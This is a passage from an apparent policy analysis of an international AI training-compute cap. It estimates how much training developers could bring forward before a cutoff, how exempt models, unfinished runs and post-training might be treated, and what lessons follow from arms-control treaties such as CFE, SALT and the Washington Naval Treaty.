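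The Soviet Union settled the matter with two statements on 14 June 1991. In the first, the legally binding *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), it counted the naval weapons towards its limits and promised an equal number of extra cuts. Except for the missile forces' vehicles and some naval aircraft, all treaty-limited weapons on land in the treaty area would count "irrespective of assignment". An appendix to the Senate report, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, says it is unfortunate that the negotiators had not written the original rule that broadly.

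The second statement was only a political commitment. The Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons east of the Urals, about a quarter of those it had moved, by the end of 1995. It also promised not to store the rest in a way that would allow their rapid return. Russia inherited these promises and missed the deadline. According to a later chapter from the Federation of American Scientists, a Russian general blamed the expense and said that weather and neglect had already made the equipment useless. In 1996 the other countries accepted a new deadline of 2000.

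Western governments got the reassigned weapons counted within seven months by withholding ratification, but they recovered only part of what had left the treaty area, and slowly. The Senate committee thought faster negotiations had been the only practical alternative. Counting each country's weapons as of the start of the talks might also have worked, because moving a tank afterwards would not have reduced the number the country had to destroy. But the Soviet Union would have had to agree, and it had an obvious reason to refuse.

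### What an exempt stock of models would look like

Developers could build an exempt stock by finishing as many large models as possible before the cutoff, but quantity matters less for models than for guns. A manufacturer had to make a second gun to supply a second buyer, whereas a developer can copy one model's weights onto as many chips as it has. Once a developer has one very capable exempt model, another of the same quality adds little, so it may do best to use its scarce chips for one larger run instead of several smaller ones. In that case, counting the models finished in the gap period would understate the rush.

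Because models can be copied, the exempt stock can also grow after the deadline. The magazine importers had to find and ship millions of objects, but a company could double its use of an exempt model by running it on twice as many chips. To prevent this, governments would have to limit use as well as training, perhaps by restricting how many chips could run each exempt model. That would reduce the reward for rushing to train before the deadline without withdrawing any model completely.

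Koper and colleagues expected the ban's effect to grow with time because old magazines eventually break or disappear. Model weights don't wear out, so an exempt model loses its importance only when permitted models become as good.

### Moving models and chips out of reach

A developer could move a model to a country outside the treaty much more easily than an army can move tanks. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. Unlike a tank, the weights can be copied and kept in both places, so a promise to destroy them would be much harder to verify than the Soviet promise to destroy tanks.

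Chips resemble tanks more closely, because inspectors can count them and watch their destruction. Moving them would take time and require a data centre with enough electricity at the destination, but tracking them could still be difficult. According to a part of the Senate report hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, American intelligence struggled in autumn 1990 to determine when individual Soviet weapons had left the treaty area. Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia planned to export almost 7,000 weapons between them, which would have reduced the number they had to destroy. A company could similarly sell chips to a buyer in a country outside the treaty before the cap took effect.

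Distance would protect the treaty's members less than it protected Western Europe. The Soviet Union would have needed months to prepare an attack with weapons stored beyond the Urals, but a data centre abroad can train a model and serve it to customers in member countries without moving any chips back. Members would have to block access to such models or persuade the host country to join.

Owners could also spread chips among small buildings in their home country. If a company divided 100,000 H100s among 20 sites, each would hold 5,000 and be too small for satellites to detect reliably. One site could perform a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days, but a run of 10²⁷ would take more than six years. Hidden sites therefore threaten a low cap much more than a high one, unless a developer can use several of them together for one run.

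Reassignment would be the easiest of these methods if a cap exempted military computing. A government could transfer a company's data centre to its army before the cap took effect and continue training there. The rule that settled the naval dispute would close this loophole if it covered every large cluster in a member country, whoever owned or operated it. Governments would have to write that rule into the first draft and let inspectors into military data centres, which both the United States and China would probably resist.

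## How much training could be brought forward before a cap

A developer may want to train a model before a cap takes effect but lack the means to do so. Most coal-burning power stations lacked the spare capacity to generate more electricity before the Acid Rain Program began. A large training run needs chips, electricity, buildings, data and staff, and it takes time even when the developer has all of these.

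### How long a large run takes

Large runs stay well below the H100's 16-bit top speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s because the chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of top speed (40% utilisation), the number of operations that 100,000 H100s perform in a day is

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP therefore takes about 290 days, or about 58 days with five times as many chips. The earlier figure of 117 days for 100,000 H100s assumed 8-bit arithmetic at half of top speed. Even 40% of top speed may be optimistic. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35% for the first large run on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. At 25%, the 290-day run would take about 470 days.

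The table shows how many 10²⁷ FLOP training runs a developer could complete one after another at 40% utilisation, using all the listed chips and adding no more. The last row is roughly OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025.

| H100s or equivalent | Time for one run | One-month gap | Six-month gap | 24-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 290 days | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 500,000 | 58 days | 0.5 | 3.1 | 12 |
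| 1.7 million | 17 days | 1.8 | 11 | 43 |

A gap of one month would therefore be too short for a developer with 500,000 chips to start and finish a run of this size, while six months would be long enough for three. For a cap at 10²⁵ FLOP, even one month is more than enough, because 100,000 chips can do a run of that size in three days.

### Chips, power and data centres

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers used at the end of 2025. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, which convert other chips to H100s by their top speed. The last column applies the arithmetic above to each developer's whole capacity.

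| Developer | H100-equivalents, central estimate | 90% range | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP using everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 17 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 18 days |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 25 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 29 days |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 48 days |

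No developer could stop all its other work, and using so many chips for one run would be difficult. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 100,000 chips, a small part of what OpenAI had. A developer's chips are spread over many data centres, and a run needs them to exchange data constantly. Developers can split a run between data centres, but a developer that had never tried it would have trouble learning how in a month.

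Capacity is also growing fast. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), Epoch AI considered another fourfold increase plausible that year. If a developer's capacity kept quadrupling smoothly each year, the last month of a two-year gap would supply more computation than the first six months. Shortening the gap from 24 months to 18 would remove more than half of the total computation.

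A developer can also rent chips. The five companies in the table probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 1 alone could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 98 days. But if several developers tried to rent chips at once, they would mostly bid up the price. The hourly price of AI chips had already risen by about 30% in 2026, even without a deadline.

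Building new computing capacity takes longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a data centre, two to three for a very large one or a power plant, and four to five for a new chip factory. Determined companies can beat these averages, as xAI did when it built Colossus in 122 days. Electricity is part of the reason for the delay. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, another 500,000 H100-equivalents would need roughly 550 megawatts, although newer chips need less.

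A six-month gap therefore gives developers time to buy chips for buildings that already have power, and a two-year gap is long enough to put up new buildings. In either case, most of the capacity that opened before the cap would come from projects begun before the announcement. Chip deliveries would also continue. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, shipments of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone came to about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI had in total nine months earlier.

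### Data, staff and the useful length of a run

Data is a less certain limit. By a common rule of thumb, a model should train on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 58 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* puts the amount used for modern models at around 10 trillion. Developers can reuse text, generate more of it with existing models, or spend more of the computation on reinforcement learning, but they may not have time to prepare good data if the gap is short. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, speculated that the high cost and slow speed of GPT-4.5 might be a sign that OpenAI was short of data, but the model's size isn't public.

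Even less is known about staff. AI Impacts asks whether a leading company could quickly carry out a 10²⁸ FLOP training run without wasting much of the computation, and leaves the question open. It doubts that researchers can switch easily between scaling up runs and improving algorithms. If they can't, a rush would depend heavily on the engineers who already manage the largest runs, and a company could not hire many more of them within six months.

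Time is also a limit on how much a single run can usefully grow. In Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*, a developer has to finish a model by a deadline and must decide when to start. Starting early gives the run more time, but starting late gives it better chips. Suppose the deadline is at time T, the run starts at time s, and a unit of training time becomes more productive at a rate g a year. The run's effective computation is then proportional to

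e^(gs) × (T − s)

The best length for a run, T − s, is 1/g, so it depends only on g, the rate of progress. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a LessWrong post, applies this to hardware progress alone. With g at 0.281 per year, no run should last longer than 42.6 months. But algorithms improve much faster than hardware. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and hardware becomes 1.35 times as cost-effective, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same figure, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

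With 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take slightly longer than that, so a developer with that many chips would gain more from adding chips than from starting earlier. With two years' notice, the best single run would start about 15 months after the announcement and finish just before the deadline. The United States similarly bunched its large nuclear tests towards the end of the period before the 150-kiloton limit took effect. If governments saw no unusual training in the first year of a long notice period, they therefore could not conclude that nobody was hurrying. With six months' notice, a developer should start at once.

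### Taking chips from experiments and customers

A company can get chips for a large training run most quickly by taking them from its other work. Those chips are already installed and powered, and it can reassign many of them within days.

In 2025, OpenAI split its computing capacity about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference (running finished models for customers). Most of the R&D share doesn't go into the large training runs that a cap would forbid. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, only 9.6% of it on final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. They found similar shares at two smaller Chinese companies, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because they use chips more efficiently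 than experiments do.

A developer with a million H100-equivalents might use 500,000 to serve customers, 450,000 for experiments and 50,000 for final training. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 19 months on those 50,000 chips. Moving half of the experimental chips to the run would shorten it to 106 days, and also moving a fifth of the chips that serve customers would shorten it to 78 days.

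Developers use experiments to learn which methods will work at full scale, so a large run designed without them may waste much of its computation. But most experiments are small enough to stay legal under a high cap, so a developer could postpone those that the large run didn't depend on. A company behind the leaders might need fewer experiments, since it can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

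Moving chips from serving customers to training reduces revenue immediately. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $30 billion in early 2026. If a company of that size moved a fifth of its inference chips to training for 78 days and lost revenue in proportion, it would give up about $1.3 billion. It could lose more if customers left permanently, although they would have fewer alternatives if rivals were also diverting chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold, so there was little idle inference capacity.

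Tencent, the Chinese internet company, told investors that when AI chips were scarce it used them itself before renting them to others, and that its cloud business would otherwise have grown faster, as DealStreetAsia's *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results* reports.

Renting all the compute instead would be expensive but affordable. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 700 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which puts the total at $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion. This is less than the $3 billion used earlier as the cost of hurrying.

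### What Chinese buyers did before export controls

The AI industry has already faced a series of expected restrictions. The United States limited sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making machines to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Chinese companies had a strong reason to buy early.

Tencent openly said it had stockpiled chips. In November 2023, a month after the United States extended its export rules, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had been the first to order Nvidia's H800 and had enough to develop its main model for at least "a couple of generations", according to Toh, in *Tencent says it stockpiled Nvidia chips but seeks Chinese replacements*. Bloomberg Law's *Tencent Stockpiled Nvidia AI Chips for ‘a Couple of Generations’* (2023) quotes his claim that Tencent had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China. Lau was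 reassuring investors and didn't say how many chips Tencent had. On a later call, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*, he still described the stockpile as strong, partly because Tencent had moved to training on smaller clusters, and buying early had given it time to adapt.

The next rush was for high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed. Yang, Potkin and Freifeld (2024) report in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* that Huawei, Baidu and smaller companies had been buying more of it from Samsung since early 2024. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of that year. The companies were buying before anyone outside the US government knew what the rule would contain. But the evidence comes from three unnamed sources, who could not say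 how much memory the buyers had stored.

The figures for chip-making machines are better. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, uses sales data obtained from five companies that make most of the world's supply. It shows that Chinese buyers spent $38 billion with them in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China's share of the lithography machines ASML sold rose from 29% in 2022 to 44% in 2023 and 59% in 2024.

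Those shares exaggerate the surge. ASML's *Financial performance* gives total sales of 449 lithography machines in 2023 and 418 in 2024. Combined with the shares, these totals imply that Chinese purchases rose by a quarter, from about 198 to 247, while everyone else's fell by a third. Some customers elsewhere had delayed new factories, which freed machines for China.

China's share of ASML's revenue then fell from 36% in 2024 to 24% in the first quarter of 2025, as one would expect after a rush. Counterpoint Research's *ASML’s 2024 Revenue Hits Record High, Logic Segment to Lead in 2025* had predicted a fall in China's share of machine sales, but attributed it mostly to ASML working through a backlog of old orders and only partly to export controls. China had also been subsidising its chip industry for years before the controls, and the annual totals can't separate purchases driven by that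 growth from purchases made early to beat the controls. The committee, which wants stricter controls, had no reason to understate the numbers. Uncertainty can also delay purchases. Sterling's (2025) *ASML says in annual report export curb worries hit customer spending* reports that it made some customers more cautious in 2024.

In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted ASML's three best machines of the type that China could still buy. Chinese orders for two of them fell to zero the next year, while orders for the NXT:1980i, an older model that remained legal for most buyers, nearly tripled. Many developers would probably respond to a compute cap in a similar way, by training models just below the limit.

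Stockpiled hardware eventually runs out. One analysis cited by the House committee estimated that Huawei could make 800,000 of its leading AI chips in 2025 with the help of stockpiled memory, but only about 300,000 in 2026 if memory stayed scarce. It attributed that stockpile to a possible breach of the export rules, so early buying may not have been the main source.

These purchases show that AI companies will spend heavily to get ahead of an uncertain rule. They are weaker evidence of how much training a cap would bring forward, because Chinese buyers could buy machines and chips that would otherwise have gone to others. Before an international cap, every large developer would want the same chips at the same time.

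### Whether developers already train as fast as they can

Developers leave few chips idle, but they use most of them for other work, so the earlier objection that they already train as fast as their chips allow is only partly right. A developer that spends a tenth of its R&D budget on final runs could do several times more large-scale training without buying anything. Developers also haven't always made each run as large as they could. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* points out that data centres kept growing while the growth of training runs slowed, which left more capacity available relative to the size of a run. Epoch AI's analysis of lead times suggests that even if investment slowed, developers could keep increasing the computation in their largest runs fivefold a year for one or two years by giving training a larger share of their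 chips.

An announcement would therefore mainly change which runs developers choose, and that choice matters because the cap applies to individual runs. A thousand experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP use as much computation as one run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but only the large run would exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers could train many more of the models the cap is meant to prevent without using more chips than before.

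The size of the surge depends heavily on the year. In the example of a developer with a million H100-equivalents, moving half of the chips used for experiments made a run of 10²⁷ FLOP possible in 106 days, so one month's notice would be too short and six months' would be enough. If OpenAI's capacity quadrupled again in 2026, to about 7 million H100-equivalents, the same proportions would give it 1.9 million for the run, which would take about 15 days. The harder problem would then be making that many chips work together, and a government that gave short notice to prevent a rush would be assuming that developers couldn't yet do this.

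## What to do with training runs already under way

A large training run lasts for months, so almost any cutoff date will fall in the middle of somebody's run. Fithian estimates four to six months for GPT-6 Astra. If five leading developers each did one five-month run a year, at unrelated times, a cutoff on any given day would have about a 93% chance of interrupting at least one run. Governments therefore have to decide what happens to unfinished runs, and developers will plan around the decision.

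### One run under four rules

Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer has started a training run that will take 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the run takes about 290 days. On the cutoff date, 174 days in, it has used 6×10²⁶ FLOP, 60% of the total, and needs another 116 days to finish.

Governments could exempt every run that has started, which would let the developer finish as planned. They could exempt only finished models, in which case the developer would lose the run. They could freeze the model at its last checkpoint, a saved copy from which training can resume. Or they could exempt only the compute used before the date and apply the cap to any compute the developer uses later, which would allow another 29 days of training.

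| Rule | Compute in the usable model (FLOP) | Time until a legal run matches it | What the rule rewards before the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt what has started | 10²⁷ | 25 months | Starting many runs, however small |
| Exempt what is finished | None | No lead | Adding chips or cutting the run short |
| Freeze at the last checkpoint | 6×10²⁶ | 20 months | Training as much as possible |
| Exempt only earlier compute | 7×10²⁶ | 21 months | Training as much as possible |

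The times assume, as before, a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. Under a freeze, the developer loses 40% of its planned compute but only about a fifth of its lead. If the value of an exempt model is proportional to that lead, it falls from the earlier figure of $20 billion to about $16 billion. With a 60% chance of a cap, the expected gain from hurrying is still about $9 billion, three times the cost.

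However, a freeze gives developers much less reason to hurry in the final days. On day 174, one more day of training adds about 0.6% to the model's compute and extends its lead by about two days. If only finished models are exempt, a developer that misses the date by one day loses the whole 25-month lead. At the rental prices used earlier, it also loses computing worth roughly $0.7 billion to $1.3 billion if it is 60% of the way through training.

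The developer could instead stop at 60% and call the model finished, because a training run has no natural end. A rule that exempts only finished models would then work like a freeze. A model stopped early performs worse than its compute suggests if it misses the smaller parameter adjustments that developers usually make towards the end of a run, but a developer that knows the date can plan the run to end on it. A frozen model would also need post-training before most customers could use it, so the severity of a freeze depends on how much further training governments allow.

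If only compute used before the cap takes effect is exempt, the size of the cap determines how much more training the developer can do. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would let it add just 1% of the planned 10²⁷ FLOP run, while a cap of 4×10²⁶ FLOP would let it finish.

### Why a start is easy to fake

Developers could exploit an exemption for runs already under way, because the first part of a large run looks like a small run. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would still allow smaller runs, so a developer could start a dozen of them before the cutoff and later claim that each was the first stage of a much larger run. Even an honest developer could extend a planned run of 10²⁷ FLOP to 3×10²⁷, unless governments had recorded its planned size.

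The United States has had a similar problem with its tax credits for wind and solar power, which depend on when a company begins construction. For years a company could qualify by spending 5% of a project's cost, so some bought solar panels before a deadline and stored them for later projects. In July 2025 Congress required wind and solar projects to begin construction by 4 July 2026 or start operating by the end of 2027 to qualify. The following month, the Treasury abolished the 5% test for all but small solar projects. Other projects had to begin with significant physical work, such as digging foundations for turbines, and then keep building. The Treasury set no minimum amount of work, but it treated construction as continuous if the company finished within four calendar years after the year it began.

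Neither the five per cent test nor the physical work test would work well for compute. Five per cent of a 10²⁷ FLOP run is 5×10²⁵ FLOP, which 100,000 H100s can do in about two weeks and which a cap of 10²⁶ would allow anyway. A training step is real work whether or not the developer means to continue, so physical work wouldn't show that a run is serious. Requiring continuous work would help more, because a developer can start a dozen runs in a week but has enough chips to keep only a few large ones going. Governments could also set an end date months away, instead of years, to stop developers from prolonging those few runs.

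American and Soviet negotiators also had to define what counted as a start in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze the two countries' long-range missile launchers for five years. It barred both from starting to build additional fixed launchers on land after 1 July 1972, but let them complete those "under active construction" on 26 May, the day of signature. The agreement did not forbid starting a launcher in June, but it did not clearly allow completing one started then. This gap lasted only five weeks, which left little time to exploit it. The two governments also agreed to observe the limits from signature, four months before the agreement entered into force.

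The text does not define "active", though the word presumably excluded sites where work had stopped. The negotiators could accept some vagueness because satellites can photograph a missile silo while workers are digging it, and both sides promised not to deliberately conceal their launchers. A training run produces no comparable visible evidence, so governments would depend on records of its progress.

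For submarines, the agreement relied less on a definition. It counted those under construction at signature, but a protocol also capped modern missile submarines at 44 for the United States and 62 for the Soviet Union, so a dispute over whether a particular submarine counted could not raise the totals. A compute treaty could similarly list the exempt runs and the size of each.

The exemption for work already started also covered anything the two countries had begun during the talks. Russian Life (2007) reports that the number of Soviet land-based long-range missiles rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 in those years. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a dramatic Soviet build-up before the agreement. Neither account shows that the Soviet Union built faster because it expected a freeze, since it was also trying to catch up with the United States.

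### How one battleship led to four more

The Washington Conference shows what can happen when a country insists on keeping something it has just finished. On 12 November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the naval powers scrap all the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) they were building. The United States, Britain and Japan would each keep one recently completed ship. Japan would keep the Nagato but scrap her sister ship, the Mutsu.

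Japan had commissioned the Mutsu on 24 October, 19 days before the conference opened. Japanese newspapers objected that Hughes had described her as merely launched, according to the Australian Press Association's *The Naval Ratio*. Japan doesn't seem to have finished her ahead of schedule, though the timing looks suspicious. In February, Hansard (1921), the record of the British Parliament, had given her probable completion date as the middle of that year. Japan may still have hurried the last stage of the work.

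The talks deadlocked on 30 November, according to Navy General Board, a naval history website. Hughes and the heads of the British and Japanese delegations then met at his home and reached a compromise in mid-December. Japan kept the Mutsu, the United States could finish two ships of its own, and Britain could build two new ones of up to 35,000 tons. In exchange, the Americans agreed to scrap two older ships and the British four. The British government explained that, once Japan had two ships of the latest design, Britain had "no alternative" if it was to preserve the agreed ratio between the fleets (Hansard, 1922).

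One exception had therefore led to four more, two of them for ships that nobody had started building. A similar bargain could follow if China insisted on keeping a model that its leading company had just finished. The United States might then demand permission to complete two runs, and a third country might ask to begin one.

Money already spent helped decide which American ships survived. Hughes first chose the Colorado and the Washington, both about 90% complete according to the official statement in the Press Association's *Smaller Navies*. He later replaced the Washington with the West Virginia because the navy had spent more on her. When the navy launched the West Virginia in November, she had cost $15 million and needed another $10 million, so she was 60% complete by cost. The two percentages evidently measured different things. A developer could similarly dispute how complete a training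 run is, and could raise the percentage by reducing the planned total. If negotiators are likely to spare whatever has cost the most, developers have a reason to spend quickly.

Britain also benefited from starts that existed mainly on paper. A few weeks before the conference, it had ordered four very large ships of the G3 design. Navy General Board describes a consensus among historians that these orders were only bargaining chips that the Treasury never intended to fund. The ships still counted towards the tonnage Britain gave up. A government could likewise announce huge training runs before talks on a cap and then offer to cancel them.

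Despite these concessions, the conference stopped most of the construction. The treaty required the three largest navies to dispose of all other capital ships, "built or building" (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). According to a later U.S. Senate document, the ships the United States scrapped included seven battleships and four battlecruisers that were still under construction. Governments can therefore agree to abandon expensive unfinished work, at least when their rivals do the same and all want to save money.

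### Stopping work where it stands

The naval treaty let each power convert two of the ships it was due to scrap, finished or not, into aircraft carriers, as long as it stayed within its limit on total carrier tonnage. Governments could similarly let a developer keep a halted model for supervised safety research, but not let the developer sell access to it.

The Washington Naval Treaty entered into force in August 1923, but by December 1922 Japan had already suspended work on the four capital ships it was building at signature, according to the Press Association's *Naval Armaments*. Continuing would have meant paying for ships that Japan would soon have to scrap. A developer that expects to lose an unfinished model would often have the same reason to stop training it.

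The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, would apply a strict version of this rule to data centres. Senator Sanders introduced the bill on 25 March 2026. From the day it became law, construction or upgrading of AI data centres could not "commence or proceed". The ban would last until Congress passed laws on product safety, workers and the effects of data centres, and expressly ended it. The bill covers any site used for AI at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts with certain power or cooling equipment. Twenty megawatts would power about 18,000 H100-equivalents, at the 1.1 kilowatts each calculated earlier.

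The word "proceed" removes the benefit of a token start, because a company that had only poured a foundation would still have to stop. The ban on upgrading should also prevent companies from finishing an empty building in time and adding chips later. But the bill doesn't require companies to close finished data centres, so they would still have a reason to finish as much as possible before the vote. The Department of Energy could check compliance through inspections and subpoenas.

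The same wording in a compute cap would in effect freeze training runs at their last checkpoint, as long as developers could keep using what they had already trained. A freeze would do less harm to a training run than to a building project, where the abandoned building deteriorates and the owner may have to keep paying contractors. A developer that saves a checkpoint every six hours would lose less than 0.1% of a 290-day run, could move its chips to permitted work the same day, and could resume from the checkpoint if governments later lifted the cap. The main loss would come from the delay, because better algorithms would gradually make the halted model obsolete.

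A freeze also avoids bargaining over individual runs, but it treats rivals unequally if they are at different stages. Suppose an American company is 90% of the way through a run of 10²⁷ FLOP and a Chinese company is 20% through one. A freeze would leave the American model with 4.5 times as much compute, and China might refuse to sign unless its company could continue. Exempting only finished models would exclude both companies' models, which is harsher but might be easier to agree on.

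The choice also depends on whether developers know the cutoff date in advance. If the cutoff is the day governments announce the cap, few developers can plan for it. Exempting runs already under way would then mostly protect developers that had not rushed to train before the cap, provided governments limited each run to its planned size. If the cutoff is months away, that exemption would encourage developers to start runs just to qualify, and an exemption for finished models would encourage them to rush. A freeze would be safer in that case, although developers would still gain from every extra day of training before the cutoff.

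## Further training of models that were allowed to stay

An exempt model is worth more if its owner may keep improving it. Developers usually spend most of a model's training compute on an initial large run on general data. They then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions, write code or reason through problems. If a cap stopped new large runs but left post-training unrestricted, the owner of an exempt model could keep adding abilities to a base that nobody else could legally build.

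The earlier examples assumed that an exempt model stands still while better algorithms help its rivals catch up. Suppose instead that its owner can add a fraction s of each year's progress through post-training, with progress measured on a logarithmic scale. The lead then lasts, in years,

ln R / [(1 − s) ln 3]

where R is the model's training compute divided by the cap, and 3 is the yearly gain from better algorithms. A model of 10²⁷ FLOP under a cap of 10²⁶ leads for 25 months if s is 0 and for 50 months if s is 0.5. As s approaches 1, rivals never catch up. If the value of an exempt model is proportional to its lead, letting the owner add half of each year's progress doubles that value from $20 billion to $40 billion.

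### How much post-training adds

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. In 2025 it reported using another 101,000 chip-hours to turn the base version of V3 into a reasoning model, R1-Zero, through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The extra training took less than 4% of the original chip time and raised the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt in a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. If the chips ran at the 15 to 35% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume, the extra training used between 5×10²² and 1.3×10²³ FLOP.

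Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check the answers. A broader but older survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), expressed the gains from many techniques as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. Most of the gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. When a technique needed fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

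Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, gave models many attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, the original models solved more problems than the versions trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training mostly made models better at finding answers already within their reach. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a model for longer and reported that it solved problems the original model failed on every attempt. Further training matters for a compute cap even if it only makes models more reliable, because a model that succeeds at the first attempt is far more useful, and possibly more dangerous, than one that succeeds once in a hundred.

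### The limit in the draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP per run, a tenth of what a new model's first run may use. It counts any training of a model created before entry into force as post-training. Otherwise, the owner of an old model could describe another large run as a first run and claim the higher limit.

Governments can't recall older models that are already published, but they can prevent large modifications to them, which need many chips.

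A run of 10²³ FLOP is 0.02% of the compute used to train an exempt model at 5×10²⁶ FLOP. A developer with 100,000 H100s could finish it in about 42 minutes at 40% utilisation. By the rules of thumb used earlier, the exempt model would have about 2 trillion parameters and would have trained on 41 trillion tokens. The allowance would cover about 8 billion more tokens, which is enough to correct particular faults or teach a narrow subject.

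The limit would probably be too low to repeat what DeepSeek did on a model that used all 2 trillion parameters for each token. V3 uses about 37 billion, so the same amount of practice would need about 55 times as much compute, or between 3×10²⁴ and 7×10²⁴ FLOP. That is 30 to 70 times the limit. The real figure could be much lower, because a more capable model might need less practice and many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. For a model like V3, the limit falls within the range of what R1-Zero needed. The limit is therefore strict for the largest exempt models but could still allow big improvements in smaller ones.

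The draft also covers training below the limit. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP must submit the code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the draft on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits but treats 30 days without a reply as approval. The agency can ask for more time, but if it were overworked and missed the deadline, the training could go ahead.

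Better methods would let developers achieve more with 10²³ FLOP each year. Based on recent data, MIRI thinks algorithms are improving much faster than threefold a year. The draft would limit all runs above 10²² FLOP to a list of approved techniques, and MIRI explains that methods invented after the agreement took effect would normally be prohibited. If inspectors could enforce this list, s would stay close to zero. But the draft's restrictions on research would also slow rivals trying to catch up, so an exempt model could keep its lead for much longer than 25 months even if nobody improved it.

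### Whether successive runs count together

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the definitions and the article on training apply the limit to each run, not to the total of successive runs. Ten post-training runs at the limit would total 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as a new model may use in its first run. Inspectors could refuse to approve a series of runs that each exceed 10²² FLOP, but the text does not require them to consider the total. Smaller runs need no approval. The draft forbids countries to split up chip clusters to avoid monitoring, so the lack of a similar rule for training runs looks like an oversight.

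Governments could fix this by also limiting the total training compute for each model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it already counts any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer toward that total. The 1976 agreement on civilian nuclear explosions likewise limited the yield of each explosion and the combined yield of a group.

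A running total is practical for a model that stays on its developer's servers. It is much harder for a published model, which thousands of people may modify separately. Governments would probably have to keep a total for each organisation and accept that modified versions could pass from one organisation to the next. They could reduce this problem by requiring every modified version to carry a record of its earlier training.

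### The European one-third guideline

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the cutoff is instead a third of a legal threshold, which is 10²⁵ FLOP for models in the highest risk class.

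| Original training compute (FLOP) | Draft treaty's limit per run, as a share of the original | One third of the original (FLOP) | One third compared with the draft treaty's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
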